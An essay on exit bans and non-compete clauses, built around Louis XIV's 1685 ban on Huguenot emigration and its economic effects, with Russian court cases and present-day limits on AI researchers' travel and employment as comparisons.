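# Exit bans on skilled workers: the French emigration ban of 1685 and limits on AI researchers' mobility

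## Background: exit bans, non-compete clauses and what it means to keep expertise

Governments and companies sometimes try to keep expertise by restricting the people who have it. A government can forbid its engineers to leave if it fears they will take what they know to a rival country, and a company with a similar fear can use a non-compete clause to bar its engineers from working for a competitor. The question is how well either restriction keeps expertise in place.

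In 1685 Louis XIV outlawed Protestantism in France and forbade the country's Protestants, known as Huguenots, to leave. About 200,000 of them left anyway, many with a skilled trade. Rival states took them in and gained from their work.

Some people who build artificial intelligence now face restrictions on where they can travel or work. The Taiwanese reporter 黃 (2026), citing Bloomberg in *怕都跑去美國？*, writes that some leading AI staff at Chinese companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek need official permission before they travel abroad. Google DeepMind has put non-compete clauses into the contracts of some of its staff in Britain. The French case is at best a partial guide to these measures, because neither resembles the persecution of a religious minority and training a large model takes different skills from weaving silk.

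### Terms

An *exit ban* is a state order that forbids people to leave the country. It can cover a whole population, as the French edict covered the Huguenots, or one person. Since 15 September 2026, China has been able to impose one on a citizen who breaks its rules on importing and exporting technology, according to The New Indian Express's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026).

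*Exit approval* is formally milder than a ban, since it requires a person to get permission before each trip abroad. Human Rights Watch (2025) described one form in China, where the authorities have long held the passports of senior officials and now also hold those of some staff at schools, universities and hospitals, who need approval to get them back. A permission rule can become a ban in practice even if its wording stays the same. In Tibet and Xinjiang, Human Rights Watch found, officials often take several years to issue a passport, or refuse one for no valid reason. In other places, some applicants give up because of the paperwork.

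A *non-compete clause* is a contract term that bars a former employee from working for a rival for a set time. A software engineer who resigns on 1 January under a six-month clause cannot start at a competitor until July. Six months is about the typical length in Great Britain, where some 5 million employees have such a clause, according to the Department for Business and Trade's *Working paper on options for reform of non-compete clauses in employment contracts* (2025). A clause's effect depends partly on its *enforceability*, meaning how far local courts will uphold it. California bans these clauses. A British court will uphold one only if the employer shows it is reasonable, and would rarely accept more than twelve months.

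*Garden leave* is a period after resignation in which the employer pays a person not to work for anyone else. A bank trader on garden leave stays at home on full salary while their knowledge of the bank's positions goes out of date. The pay is the main practical difference from a non-compete clause, though France, Germany and Italy also require employers to compensate workers while a non-compete clause is in force.

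All of these are defences against *brain drain*, the loss of skilled people from a country, region or firm to others. The usual example is a doctor who trains in a poor country and emigrates to practise in a rich one.

Part of what such people take with them is *tacit knowledge*, know-how that is hard to write down and that one learns by working with someone who has it. An example is a glassblower's sense of when the melt is ready. The recipe for the glass is *codified knowledge*, which is recorded in text, drawings, code or files and can travel without its author. A rule that keeps a person in place retains the tacit knowledge reasonably well, but it does much less to retain the recipe, which someone else can carry across the border.

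### Four things that "keeping expertise" can mean

People who propose these restrictions tend to talk as if expertise were a single object that is either kept or lost. There are at least four results they might want:

- The person stays in the country, or at the firm.
- The knowledge does not reach the rival, whether or not the person does.
- The person goes on working well. An expert who stays but stops trying, or moves to another field, is of little use to anyone.
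- New people keep arriving. A country or lab that is hard to leave is also a riskier place to join or return to, and the people who stay away for that reason are a loss too, called *deterred entry* here.

A policy can keep a person without protecting their knowledge, or the other way round. Garden leave lets the person go but aims to delay their next job until what they know is out of date. An exit ban makes the person stay, and the case of Arkadiy Bartik illustrates how little else that can achieve.

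Bartik led a team at Raduga, a Russian state design bureau that developed rocket and space devices. He resigned in August 1996, after handing back his classified notebooks. Early the next year his father fell ill in Germany, and Bartik applied for a passport to visit him. On the bureau's recommendation, the passport office refused him one until 2001. It acted under a law that let the state keep people in the country for up to five years after they last had access to top-secret information. The ban expired on 14 August 2001. Bartik got his passport that October and moved to the United States.

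So Bartik stayed in Russia for exactly as long as the ban lasted, but the ban achieved very little on the other three counts. In *Bartik v. Russia* (2006), the European Court of Human Rights found no link between the ban and the protection of secrets. The Soviet state that devised the rule had also censored letters and forbidden unsupervised contact with foreigners. Russia had since dropped both controls, so anyone could post a secret abroad or tell it to a foreign visitor in Moscow. Nobody alleged that Bartik had done so. The ban also got Raduga no more of his work, because he had already resigned when it began.

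The judges did not examine the effect on new recruits, but an engineer considering a job at such a bureau could see that Bartik had gone twenty-four years, from 1977 to 2001, without a trip abroad. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that suggests a similar effect in China, where controls on AI staff may push specialists with global ambitions to choose early in their careers between staying and leaving. Nobody has yet measured this predicted effect.

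The Court's reasoning about secrecy is strongest for knowledge that can be written down. The details of a rocket test can be sent in a letter, but an engineer's sense of why the last three tests failed probably can't, and a rival who wants it may need the engineer on site for months. A ban on emigrating to work for that rival is therefore easier to justify than a ban on visiting a sick father, and the Court ruled only on the second kind. It noted that Armenia and Ukraine let people who had known state secrets travel privately but temporarily restricted their permanent emigration. It did not rule on whether those emigration restrictions were acceptable.

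### The right to leave in international law

The main treaty on the right to leave a country is the *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (1966), a United Nations agreement. Under Article 12, "Everyone shall be free to leave any country, including his own." A state may restrict this right by law if the restriction is necessary to protect national security, public order, health, morals or other people's rights, and is compatible with the rest of the treaty. A government that wanted to stop AI researchers from leaving would presumably rely on national security. In an officially proclaimed emergency that threatens the life of the nation, it could also suspend Article 12 itself, as far as the situation strictly required.

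The scope of the security exception depends on what "necessary" means. The fullest interpretation of Article 12 is *General Comment No. 27* (1999) by the UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the treaty. In the Committee's reading, the right covers short trips as well as emigration, and it includes the right to a passport. A law that restricts it must use precise criteria and must not give officials unlimited discretion. The restriction must be able to achieve its protective purpose, be the least intrusive measure that would do so, and be proportionate to the interest it protects.

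For example, the UN Human Rights Committee said that a state fails these tests if it stops someone from leaving merely because that person holds "State secrets". The state has to show that this person's departure, on this occasion, poses a danger that no less restrictive measure would address. A rule requiring every senior engineer in an industry to ask permission to travel would be hard to defend on that standard. The Committee also listed common obstacles that worried it, including demands for supporting statements from an employer and restrictions on family members travelling together.

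Another part of the treaty bears on whether the person goes on working well. Article 8 prohibits forced labour, with exceptions for such things as military service and emergencies that threaten the community. Even where a state may lawfully keep a scientist in the country, then, it may not ordinarily compel that scientist to do research. (Whether anyone could get good research out of a person that way is a separate problem.)

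All this restrains governments less than the wording suggests. The Committee's comments are influential as interpretation, but they are not court orders. China signed the Covenant in October 1998 but had not ratified it by mid-2014, according to Human Rights in China's *UN Treaty Bodies and China*, and Human Rights Watch still described it as a signatory in 2025. A state that has only signed a treaty does not take on its specific obligations.

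Russia had less excuse because it was a party to both the Covenant and the European Convention on Human Rights, whose Fourth Protocol contains nearly the same right. In 1996, the year Bartik resigned, it also undertook, as part of its application to join the Council of Europe, the organisation behind that convention, to end "with immediate effect" its restrictions on travel by people who knew state secrets. Russia lost Bartik's case ten years later, but the rule was still in force when it lost again in the European Court of Human Rights' *Soltysyak v. Russia* (2011). By then, no other member state still restricted private trips in this way. The court ruled against the same ban again in *Berkovich and Others v. Russia*.

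### Who enforces a ban, and who enforces a contract

Officials enforce an exit ban at the passport office and the border, before the person leaves. Breaking it is usually an offence; in 1685 the French crown threatened to send men to the galleys if they tried to leave. Anyone contesting the ban must do so from inside the country while it remains in force. Bartik, a rocket engineer, went to a government commission, then the Moscow City Court, then the Supreme Court, and lost each time. He applied to the European Court of Human Rights in February 2000 and won in December 2006, more than five years after the ban had expired. The court awarded him 3,000 euros for distress and 1,600 euros for costs, an expense that a government might readily accept if it badly wanted to hold a rocket engineer for five years.

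A non-compete clause is enforced by the former employer, not by officials who stop people from leaving. The employer has to find out about the new job, decide that a lawsuit is worth the trouble and, in Britain, persuade a court that the clause is reasonable. The employee risks a court order, damages and a legal bill, since the loser in a British case generally pays the winner's costs. Breaking a clause does not ordinarily lead to prison, and Article 11 of the *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* prohibits imprisonment merely for being unable to fulfil a contract. Because the penalty is mostly financial, a rival who wants the person enough can offer to cover it or wait out a six-month clause.

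Many people obey non-compete clauses that no court would uphold, because they believe the clauses are binding or cannot afford to challenge them. Unchallenged clauses cost the employer almost nothing. In a YouGov survey cited by the Department for Business and Trade, around half of respondents thought their employer would be likely or very likely to enforce a non-compete clause.

The two instruments also protect against different rivals. An exit ban does not stop an engineer from joining a domestic competitor. A non-compete clause can, but it does not stop the engineer from emigrating, and how enforceable it is abroad depends on the courts there.

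Some rules combine an exit ban with a non-compete clause. In 1999 Sergey Soltysyak, an army officer at the Baikonur launch site, signed a contract accepting that the state might restrict his right to travel in return for access to secret information. He retired in 2004 and applied for a passport, which the police refused. The Russian government argued that he had agreed to a possible five-year restriction and had received a twenty per cent pay rise for it, much as an employer would defend a non-compete clause. But the state was enforcing the agreement, and no new employer could buy him out of it. The European Court of Human Rights held that his signature made no difference, because he could have passed on what he knew without going abroad or even meeting anyone. Soltysyak had told the court that the government never explained how the ban served national security, and that twenty per cent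 was not enough for five years in which he could not leave the country to see his closest relatives.

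## How the French ban of 1685 worked and why so many left

Henry IV ended a long civil war between Catholics and Protestants with the Edict of Nantes of 1598, which gave French Protestants, known as Huguenots, the right to worship in public. His grandson Louis XIV wanted them back in the Catholic church. From the 1660s Louis closed Protestant churches and barred Protestants from one occupation after another, and from 1681 his officials billeted soldiers on Protestant families until they converted. This practice became known as the *dragonnades*, after the dragoons who carried it out. In October 1685 Louis ended all remaining toleration with the Edict of Fontainebleau, which historians call the Revocation.

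### The clauses on leaving

In Article X, Louis forbade his Protestant subjects to leave the kingdom or send their goods out of it. The penalty was the galleys for men, and imprisonment and confiscation of property for women (translation in the Hanover Historical Texts Project's *Revocation of the Edict of Nantes*, 1995). The galleys were warships, most of them based at Marseille, rowed by convicts chained to the benches. Article IX gave Protestants who had already left four months to return and reclaim their property, after which the crown would keep it.

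Pastors, by contrast, had to leave within a fortnight if they would not become Catholics, and they risked the galleys if they stayed longer or preached in the meantime. Louis feared that they would preach resistance, as van der Linden (2022) explains in *The Revocation of the Edict of Nantes*. He still preferred that they convert, and he offered them good terms. The French text in the Musée protestant's *Édit portant révocation de l'Edit de Nantes* (2014) includes two articles that are missing from the English version. Under these, a pastor who converted got a pension for life, a third larger than his old salary, and could qualify as a lawyer without the usual three years of study.

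About four in five pastors refused to convert and left France. The Musée protestant's *Emigration* counts 560 departures among 700 pastors, and Davis, in *Louis XIV and the Revocation of the Edict of Nantes*, counts 620 among about 780. According to *Les Huguenots*, an 1886 history by de Janzé, a former French deputy who detested the policy, an order of 21 October let even pastors take only children aged seven or under. The four pastors of Metz left sixteen older children behind when they took a boat down the Moselle into exile.

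Article XII allowed all other Protestants to go on living in France, trading and enjoying their property, provided they did not meet to worship. Many might have found staying bearable if Louis had meant this. But on 8 November his secretary of war, the Marquis de Louvois, wrote to an official in Normandy that Protestants were wrong to think the article protected them, and told him to billet more soldiers on the stubborn ones. Van der Linden thinks Louis probably included the article to placate foreign Protestant rulers.

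Books date the edict to 17, 18 or 22 October. Ministers finished the text on the 17th and Louis signed it on the 18th. A Paris court registered it on the 22nd, according to a note in a 1685 printing, *Edit du roy portant défenses de faire aucun exercice public*. The deadlines for pastors and exiles ran from the date of publication.

### Sixteen years of earlier bans

Louis first forbade Protestants to emigrate in 1669 and renewed the ban in 1683. The historian Bertrand van Ruymbeke writes in Christianity Today's *Escape from Babylon* that the 1669 decree punished emigration with death and confiscation of property. On 31 May 1685, a few months before the Revocation, Louis replaced death with the galleys for men and life imprisonment for women. He described this as a milder penalty that people might actually fear, but De Janzé's explanation is that there were too many offenders to execute.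 Both explanations suggest that the death penalty had not stopped people from leaving.

Louis tightened the ban several times after the Revocation. In 1686 he extended it to "new converts", the Protestants who had given in and become Catholics, because many of them were leaving too. In October 1687 he introduced the death penalty for anyone who helped a fugitive. He reinforced the ban again in 1699, which suggests that it had not worked.

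Neither van der Linden nor the Musée protestant mentions Louis opening the frontier, even for a month. If he had, the number who left would be strong evidence of how many people the ban was holding back. The crown did let some individuals go. A court in Toulouse sentenced a man named Mascarenc to the galleys for trying to leave. He appealed and spent two years in prison. Then guards blindfolded him, carried him to the frontier in a sedan chair and ordered him never to return.

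David Serres waited much longer. He was 21 when officials arrested him on 7 November 1685 as he tried to leave France with his two brothers. A court sent all three to the galleys for life. He was one of 136 Protestant convicts released on 20 June 1713, as Whelan (2010) records in *Résistance et spiritualité dans les témoignages des galériens pour la foi*. Queen Anne of England had pressed Louis to free them. Louis did so on condition that they leave the country, according to the Musée protestant's *Sentenced to the galleys*.

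Emigration did rise and fall, though apparently not because the law changed. It was heaviest from 1686 to 1689, slowed during France's war with an alliance of mostly Protestant powers, and picked up again after the peace of 1697. The war must have made travel harder. It may also have given people a reason to wait, because many Huguenots hoped that defeat would force Louis to restore the Edict of Nantes, but the peace left his religious policy intact.

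### Guards, informers and the galleys

Escape cost money, and officials tried to stop Protestants from raising it. Louis annulled any sale of land or buildings that a Protestant had made in the year before leaving. For a price, some buyers agreed to backdate the contract. The crown then forbade anyone of Protestant birth to sell such property without permission, and kept renewing the rule until 1778. Furniture was hard to sell too. In Metz the authorities forbade people to buy from Protestants, and one refugee recalled getting a quarter of what his belongings were worth. Officials in Tours listed ninety-five Protestants who had sold household goods, including a woman who got four livres and ten sous for two cupboards. De Janzé took many of these details from refugees' accounts and local records, so they are more reliable than his polemical tone might suggest.

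Alongside the exit ban, France had a system of exit approval. A Protestant who wanted to travel openly needed a passport, which the authorities came to issue only if both the bishop and the intendant, the king's chief official in the province, agreed. They also came to require a large deposit, which the traveller lost by not returning.

People who tried to leave without papers had to get past patrols. In Normandy, eight navy ships and extra guards watched the coast, and officials searched for stowaways on every vessel going down the Seine between Rouen and Le Havre.

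The crown also rewarded informers. A Catholic who denounced a family preparing to flee received a third of its property, according to van Ruymbeke, and the guards who made the arrest shared the rest. Relatives of people who had already escaped often hid the departure so that they could keep sending the rents abroad, and an informer who revealed it received half of what the fugitive had left behind.

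*Les amitiés des galères reconsidérées* (Whelan, 2021) follows one group of prisoners from arrest to the galleys. René Barraud de La Cantinière, a 35-year-old nobleman from Poitou, and two of his neighbours tried to escape through the Île de Ré, an island off the west coast where many foreign ships anchored. Guards caught all three and held them in the island's fortress until 26 March 1686, when they went to Poitiers for trial. About a month later, the court sentenced them to the galleys for life. After months in prison at Tours, they joined the "great chain", the column of convicts that walked to Marseille, and arrived at the end of December. About 175 Protestants were already in the galleys, and by 1693 there were nearly 500. Barraud and one of his neighbours died that year, while the other lived until 1707.

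Few people who tried to leave were sent to the galleys. The Musée protestant counts 1,550 men sent there for their faith between 1680 and 1748. Only 22 per cent of them, about 340, had tried to leave, while more than half had attended illegal services. Van Ruymbeke gives similar figures for 1685 to 1715: about 1,500 men, nearly a quarter of them sentenced for trying to leave. Of the Protestants who arrived at the galleys in those years, 44 per cent died in captivity.

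These figures undercount the people guards stopped, because a prisoner could often get out by renouncing Protestantism. Baron Collot d'Escury did so when guards caught him on his way to join his wife and children. He then collected his youngest child from a friend's house and escaped. A Madame Bonneau of Rennes reached England with five small children, but her husband, whom guards had arrested three times, was still in France, in prison or in the galleys.

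### How people got out

Most people who escaped paid for help. Guides knew the paths to the frontier, and fishermen rowed passengers out to English or Dutch ships waiting off the coast. Fugitives could buy maps marked with a route and lists of inns and houses that would take in Protestants. They kept some money to bribe the guards.

There was a busy trade in passports. Officials hanged the forgers they caught, but some officials sold genuine passports themselves. The most common trick was to borrow a passport from a Catholic. Madame de la Chesnaye travelled on the passport of a maid with a very blotchy complexion, so she rubbed her face with nettles every morning to match the description. An officer named Fromont reached a frontier town with several Protestants disguised as soldiers and asked the guard whether anyone had passed through. When the guard said that people had, with good papers,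 Fromont shouted that the papers were forged and that he had orders to catch the fugitives, and the party galloped across the frontier.

On some days in 1687 as many as 350 refugees reached Geneva.

Merchants also got their wealth out. Louis had ships searched for barrels of gold, but merchants used bills of exchange, written orders that let someone pay in money at Lyon and draw it out in Amsterdam or London. Landowners could not move their land this way. Craftsmen had little need to transfer wealth, since most of what they had to sell was their skill.

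### How many left

Because leaving was illegal, nobody counted the emigrants as they left. Historians mostly estimate how many settled in each receiving country and add up the figures. Niggemann's *Background of the Huguenot Migration* and van Ruymbeke each give a set of such estimates.

| Where they settled | Niggemann | Van Ruymbeke |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch Republic | about 50,000 (estimates run from 35,000 to 75,000) | 65,000 |
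| England and Ireland | 50,000 | 60,000 |
| German states | 40,000 | 30,000 |
| Switzerland | 20,000 | 25,000 |
| Scandinavia, Russia and the colonies | about 4,500 | a few thousand at most |
| Sum | about 165,000 | about 180,000 |

The Dutch figure accounts for much of the uncertainty. Niggemann's column adds up to about 150,000 with the lowest Dutch figure and about 190,000 with the highest, which is close to his range of 150,000 to 200,000 for the whole emigration.

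Counts of arrivals can include the same refugees more than once, because they moved on. A church register in Frankfurt lists nearly 98,000 refugees between 1685 and 1705, but Frankfurt was a stop on the way to other places, so adding its register to the figures for Brandenburg or Hesse counts the same families twice. This may be one reason some older estimates were so much higher, such as one nineteenth-century writer's figure of 500,000.

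The best-known contemporary estimate is lower. In a 1689 memorandum urging Louis to recall the Huguenots, the military engineer Vauban put the loss at 80,000 to 100,000 people, according to the Musée protestant's *The reactions in France*. Emigration continued for more than two decades after he wrote.

The figure of about 200,000 emigrants is still common and appears in both *Immigration and the Diffusion of Technology* (Hornung, 2014) and *France's Economic Wound* (Diebolt and Huesler, 2025). It is at the upper end of modern counts and fits best if it covers departures up to 1715. Van der Linden estimates that 150,000 had escaped by 1700.

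His figure is about a fifth of all Huguenots, since he puts their number at 730,000. Niggemann starts from 900,000 Huguenots and also arrives at about a fifth, or 1 per cent of the French population. Van Ruymbeke's numbers imply a share closer to a quarter. By all three estimates, at least three in four Huguenots stayed in France.

### The decision to leave

Louis did not expect an exodus. According to Hornung, he assumed that only people who were in trouble with creditors or had no property or special skills would leave. This was reasonable in that someone with a house, a workshop and regular customers has more to lose by leaving, but he misjudged how much people had to gain.

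Both halves fit into a simple formula. A person leaves if

*G* > *C* + *p* × *F*

where *G* is the gain from leaving, meaning how much better life would be abroad than at home; *C* is the cost of the journey; *p* is the chance of capture; and *F* is how bad the penalty would be. An exit ban works through the last term. Guards and informers raise *p*, and harsher sentences raise *F*.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the journey costs a weaver two years' earnings. Without a ban, he leaves if the gain is worth more than that. Now suppose there is a ban, guards catch one fugitive in ten, and he considers being sent to the galleys as bad as losing twenty years' earnings. The ban adds an expected loss of 0.1 × 20 = 2 years' earnings, so he leaves only if the gain is worth more than four.

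In quiet times, this weaver might gain one year's earnings by moving to Amsterdam. He stays, and would stay even if the frontier were open. Then soldiers move into his house, and he learns that the authorities may take his children away to raise them as Catholics. The gain from leaving rises to six, so he goes in spite of the ban. His neighbour, who minds the Catholic mass less, puts the gain at three. She would have left through an open frontier, but she stays because of the ban. (Strictly, *G* should be multiplied by the chance of getting through, since a person who is caught never enjoys it. With these numbers that changes nobody's decision.)

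The ban makes a difference only to people like the neighbour, whose gain is between two and four. Their number cannot be worked out from the number who left. Imagine two towns, each with a hundred Protestant families under this sort of pressure:

| Gain from leaving | Families in town A | Families in town B | With a ban | Without a ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 78 | stay | stay |
| 3 | 30 | 2 | stay | leave |
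| 6 | 20 | 20 | leave | leave |

With the ban, twenty families leave each town, roughly the share of Huguenots who left France. Without it, fifty would leave town A and twenty-two would leave town B. The ban therefore keeps thirty families in town A and two in town B, but someone who counted only departures would think it worked equally well in both.

Exact figures for punishments are hard to establish. About 340 men went to the galleys for trying to leave. Even if only one emigrant in four was a grown man, that is fewer than one such sentence for every hundred men who escaped. Fugitives did not know these odds, but they knew about the galleys. According to the Musée protestant, the courts sent Protestants there to set an example and spread fear rather than to supply rowers. People's decisions about whether to flee depended on the risk as they imagined it, which nobody recorded.

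Confiscation fits better with the cost of the journey than under *F*, because the crown took emigrants' property whether or not it caught them. It therefore hurt landowners most and people who lived by a skill least, which would have given a government that wanted to keep its craftsmen reason to worry.

Persecution, meanwhile, kept increasing what Huguenots stood to gain by leaving. Judith Giton's family in southern France had soldiers lodged in their house for eight months before fleeing one night in 1684, while the soldiers slept in the family's bed. A family could usually get rid of the soldiers by converting to Catholicism, and some towns converted before any arrived. Van Ruymbeke estimates that about 500,000 Huguenots renounced their faith. For many of them, life after converting was tolerable as long as officials did not look too closely at what they believed.

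But conversion did not end the pressure. A declaration of January 1686 ordered that Protestant families' children between five and sixteen be placed in Catholic custody, according to the Musée protestant's *The Edict of Fontainebleau or the Revocation (1685)*. This gave parents a strong reason to leave even after the soldiers had gone. Louis was making it harder to leave France while also making life there harder, and the 150,000 to 200,000 departures are the net result.

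### Evidence on what would have happened without a ban

Separating the effect of the ban from that of the persecution would require a comparison with a country that persecuted its Protestants just as harshly but let them leave. There is no good match, because seventeenth-century rulers who outlawed a religion usually ordered its followers to leave. The Musée protestant calls the French ban unique in the European law of the time. The available evidence therefore comes from within France.

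Van Ruymbeke estimates that no more than 20,000 Huguenots left France between 1520 and 1660, before the bans, and about 180,000 left between 1680 and 1705. The earlier period included massacres and decades of civil war, yet departures averaged under 150 a year, compared with about 7,000 a year in the later one. So most Protestants did not leave merely because they could. Only the persecution of the 1680s caused an exodus, and the ban did not prevent it.

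Differences between regions suggest that the difficulty of leaving mattered as well. Davis reports that about 40 per cent of Protestants in the northern provinces left, but only 16 per cent in the south and 2 per cent in the Cévennes, mountains well inland. People near a coast or a border had a shorter and safer journey. If distance and risk put people off to that extent, guards and informers probably did too. The comparison is imperfect, however, because Protestants in the Cévennes also had less to gain by leaving. They lived close together, which made persecution easier to bear and resistance easier to organise.

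The pastors are the closest available comparison to a group without a ban. They had to choose between converting and leaving, with the frontier open to them for a fortnight, and about 80 per cent left. If all 730,000 Huguenots had faced that choice and made it in the same way, about 580,000 would have gone, some 430,000 more than van der Linden's estimate of those who did. The 430,000 is best read as a ceiling on how many people the ban kept in France, and it is much too high as an estimate. Pastors were presumably the most committed Protestants in the country, and they could not keep their profession if they stayed. An ordinary family could convert on paper, keep the workshop and go on praying at home. The regional figures make it unlikely that the true number was close to zero, but they do not show where it lay between zero and 430,000.

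## What France lost

France kept most of its Protestant workforce after 1685, though the ban may or may not have been the reason. It is harder to say whether the workers who mattered most stayed, and people have disagreed about this since the 1680s.

### Vauban's complaint

The best-known warning is Vauban's memorandum pleading for the Huguenots' recall. The 2011 edition dates it to October 1689, when France was at war with an alliance led by William of Orange. According to the Musée protestant's *The reactions in France and abroad*, Vauban sent it to Louvois, who had ordered more soldiers into Huguenot homes four years earlier.

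Much of Vauban's *Mémoire pour le rappel des huguenots* lists the damage to France. Besides the emigrants themselves, he wrote, the country had lost more than thirty million livres in coin and most of its trade. The exodus had weakened crafts that had brought in money from all over Europe, and foreigners had not known how to practise most of these crafts. Enemy fleets had gained eight or nine thousand of the kingdom's best sailors, and enemy armies had gained five or six hundred officers and ten or twelve thousand soldiers, who were more battle-hardened than the troops they joined.

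Vauban also feared that if the crown stayed harsh, more people would leave every day, and that with each one France would lose a subject and gain an enemy. When a French sailor joins the Dutch fleet, the French lose a man and the Dutch gain one, so the difference in manpower between the two fleets changes by two, compared with one if he had drowned.

Forcing the remaining Protestants to stay also harmed France. Vauban doubted that any of the converts were sincere. He thought the persecution had given William of Orange loyal friends inside France who told him everything that happened there. If he was right, the ban kept in France some of the people most willing to pass on its secrets.

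His figures are hard to trust in detail. *Études sur la révocation de l'édit de Nantes* (Puaux and Sabatier, 1886) quotes the same passage with sixty million livres instead of thirty. The soldiers, officers and sailors add up to about 20,000, more than a fifth of the 80,000 to 100,000 emigrants he counted, including women and children. That would have left few grown men for anything else. The number of officers is more believable. *Robin Gwynn. The Huguenots in Later Stuart Britain. Volume III* (Harris, 2024) reports that the historian Robin Gwynn finds about 500 Huguenot officers in the army that conquered Ireland for William.

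### Scoville and his critics

Complaints like Vauban's grew into a story about the ruin of France. Cabanel (2017), in *Enchanter, désenchanter l'histoire du refuge huguenot*, traces it from an anonymous pamphlet of 1687 to the aftermath of France's defeat by Prussia in 1870, when a book by the Scottish writer Samuel Smiles appeared in French. Smiles saw a moral in the town of Sedan, which had been a centre of Protestant learning until the Revocation. The Prussians won there with some 80 senior officers of Huguenot descent in their army. Cabanel thinks the story lasted partly because it consoled the Huguenots' descendants, who could believe that the persecutor had been punished for what he did.

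The economic historian Warren Scoville did much to undermine this account. In *The Huguenots in the French Economy, 1650–1750* (1953), he examined the Protestants' place in commerce, industry and finance, and discussed them as a "penalized minority". The phrase reflects the idea that people the state bars from public office put their energy into business instead. If this is correct, the Protestants who stayed after 1685 had more reason than ever to remain in trade.

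Scoville followed the article with a book, *The Persecution of Huguenots and French Economic Development, 1680–1720* (1960). Van der Linden draws on it when he describes France's economic losses as limited. War and taxation drained the royal finances far more than the exodus did, and Catholics quickly took over the trades that Protestants had dominated. Some refugees also came back, because they were disappointed with exile and Louis kept promising to return their property.

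Some industries did decline. Diebolt and Huesler, citing Scoville's articles, report that lace-making, textiles, glass and metalworking shrank, and they attribute this to a shortage of credit after Protestant money left the country. That is a loss of capital more than of skill. This explanation is compatible with van der Linden's account, since an industry short of credit may suffer even more from a long war and the taxes that pay for it.

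Gwynn argues that Scoville seriously underestimated the harm, partly because he counted the exodus only from 1685, although Huguenots had been fleeing the dragonnades since 1681. But most of the evidence in Gwynn's book, as Harris describes it, concerns how the exiles helped Louis's enemies through their part in the revolution that put William on the English throne, in the Irish war and in the founding of the Bank of England. Harris suspects that the revolution would have happened without the Revocation. In any case, Scoville was asking about French industry, which could have got through the exodus quite well even if French foreign policy suffered.

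### Looking for the damage town by town

The emigration hit some towns much harder than others. Within a few years, Nîmes lost 12 per cent of its population, Metz 15 per cent and Sedan 20 per cent, while Rouen and Lyon stayed about the same size. These figures come from an LSE Business Review blog post by the economic historian Cédric Chambru, who used these differences between towns to look for economic damage. He presented the underlying paper to the European Economic Association in August 2020.

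Chambru mapped the Protestant communities of the late seventeenth century and matched them with a record of where France had a textile industry in 1708. He added data on wheat prices and food riots before and after the Revocation, and literacy rates for about 800 localities. He used a database of Huguenot refugees to identify the areas they had left. He could then compare Protestant areas with the rest of France, and areas that lost many Protestants with areas that lost few.

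He found little sign of an economic disaster. In 1708, textile industries were still more common in areas with a Protestant community, even after he allowed for trade links, urbanisation and geography. The Huguenots' departure had no significant effect on whether an area had a textile industry. Wheat prices in Protestant areas did not diverge from those elsewhere, which suggests merchants were still moving grain between regions.

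Before 1685, areas with many Protestants had about as many food riots as the rest of France. Afterwards they had relatively fewer, and the whole difference came from the areas that many Protestants had fled. Chambru suggests that people there may have been better off in the short run, because a smaller population can mean higher wages and more output per head. Alternatively, soldiers stationed in Protestant districts may have kept crowds off the streets.

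The evidence on literacy, by contrast, suggests a loss. Areas with a larger Protestant population were more literate in both the late seventeenth and the eighteenth century, but this advantage was smaller where many Protestants had left. This may be partly because people who could read had gone. Chambru thinks the exodus may also have slowed the spread of education, which would do harm over generations.

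Chambru called these findings preliminary, and in March 2026 his website still listed the project under data collection, with no published version. His doctoral thesis, *Environmental shocks, religious struggle, and resilience* (2019), includes an earlier treatment of the subject.

Even if the findings hold up, they cover only some kinds of loss. A town that lost its five best masters but kept two hundred ordinary looms still had a textile industry. By 1708, Catholics had also had twenty-three years to take over abandoned workshops. Wheat prices are a reasonable test of the grain trade, but a Lyon merchant house could have lost all its London customers without affecting the price of wheat.

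### The effect on industry in 1839

Diebolt and Huesler reach a gloomier conclusion from later evidence. They used baptism registers from about 120 Protestant congregations to work out how far baptisms had fallen in each district, then compared the falls with French industrial censuses of 1839 and 1860. They compared districts within the same *département*, the French equivalent of a county, so that regional differences would not distort the result.

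Baptisms fell by an average of 20 per cent. A fall of that size was associated with 4.4 per cent fewer industrial firms, 5.8 per cent fewer industrial workers and 5.1 per cent lower wages for men in 1839. The total value of industrial output was not significantly lower that year, but by 1860 it was 2.8 per cent lower, or about 480,000 francs per district.

This is the most ambitious attempt so far to measure what France lost, but there are several reasons for caution:

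- The main estimates for 1839 rest on only 48 districts.
- The measure compares baptisms in 1578–1610 with those in 1679–1692, so it includes decline from long before the Revocation.
- Louis ordered in October 1685 that newborn Protestants be baptised as Catholics. A congregation's register could therefore stop even if every family stayed in town.
- In one district baptisms rose by 941 per cent. The paper's summary statistics imply that this district alone accounts for about four-fifths of the variation in the measure across 58 districts. If it is among the 48, the estimates may depend heavily on it.

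Diebolt and Huesler's wage estimates suggest that losing Huguenots did more harm to districts near a university, because Huguenots who stayed raised wages more there. Yet Diebolt and Huesler also conclude that the damage was worst in districts far from universities and high courts, because nothing there could replace what the Huguenots had provided.

Their results do not necessarily contradict Chambru's. He looked at whether an area still had a textile industry after one generation, while they looked at how large its industry was after five or six. A town's industry can survive but grow more slowly than its neighbour's, and Chambru's finding on literacy suggests one possible reason.

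### Weavers, linen and printed cotton

Rouen's total population held steady, but the number of new master weavers fell along with Protestant baptisms. Diebolt and Huesler, relying on Scoville, put the fall at 0.9 per cent for each 1 per cent fall in baptisms. Masters also trained apprentices, so the city was losing teachers as well as workers. Some of the missing weavers may have stayed in France, though, because the crown was shutting Protestants out of the guilds, which decided who could become a master.

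Picardy's linen trade lost an organiser when Louis Crommelin, a master manufacturer from Saint-Quentin, crossed into the Dutch Republic in 1685 with several relatives and some capital. He later accepted William's invitation to Ireland, where his colony of refugees was exporting fine linen to London and Amsterdam by 1710. It is unclear whether Crommelin took any secret process with him, because the spinning equipment he introduced in Ireland was Dutch. France lost his knowledge of how to set up and run a linen industry, and probably some foreign customers once he had set one up in Ireland.

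Regulation did much of the damage to France's printed cotton trade. In 1686 Louis banned cotton printing under pressure from silk and woollen manufacturers, whose cloth competed with printed cottons (Gril-Mariotte 2016). The ban gave Protestant cotton printers a commercial reason to leave France as well as a religious one. Gril-Mariotte cautions, however, that Protestant entrepreneurs were less prominent in the trade in the seventeenth century than in the eighteenth.

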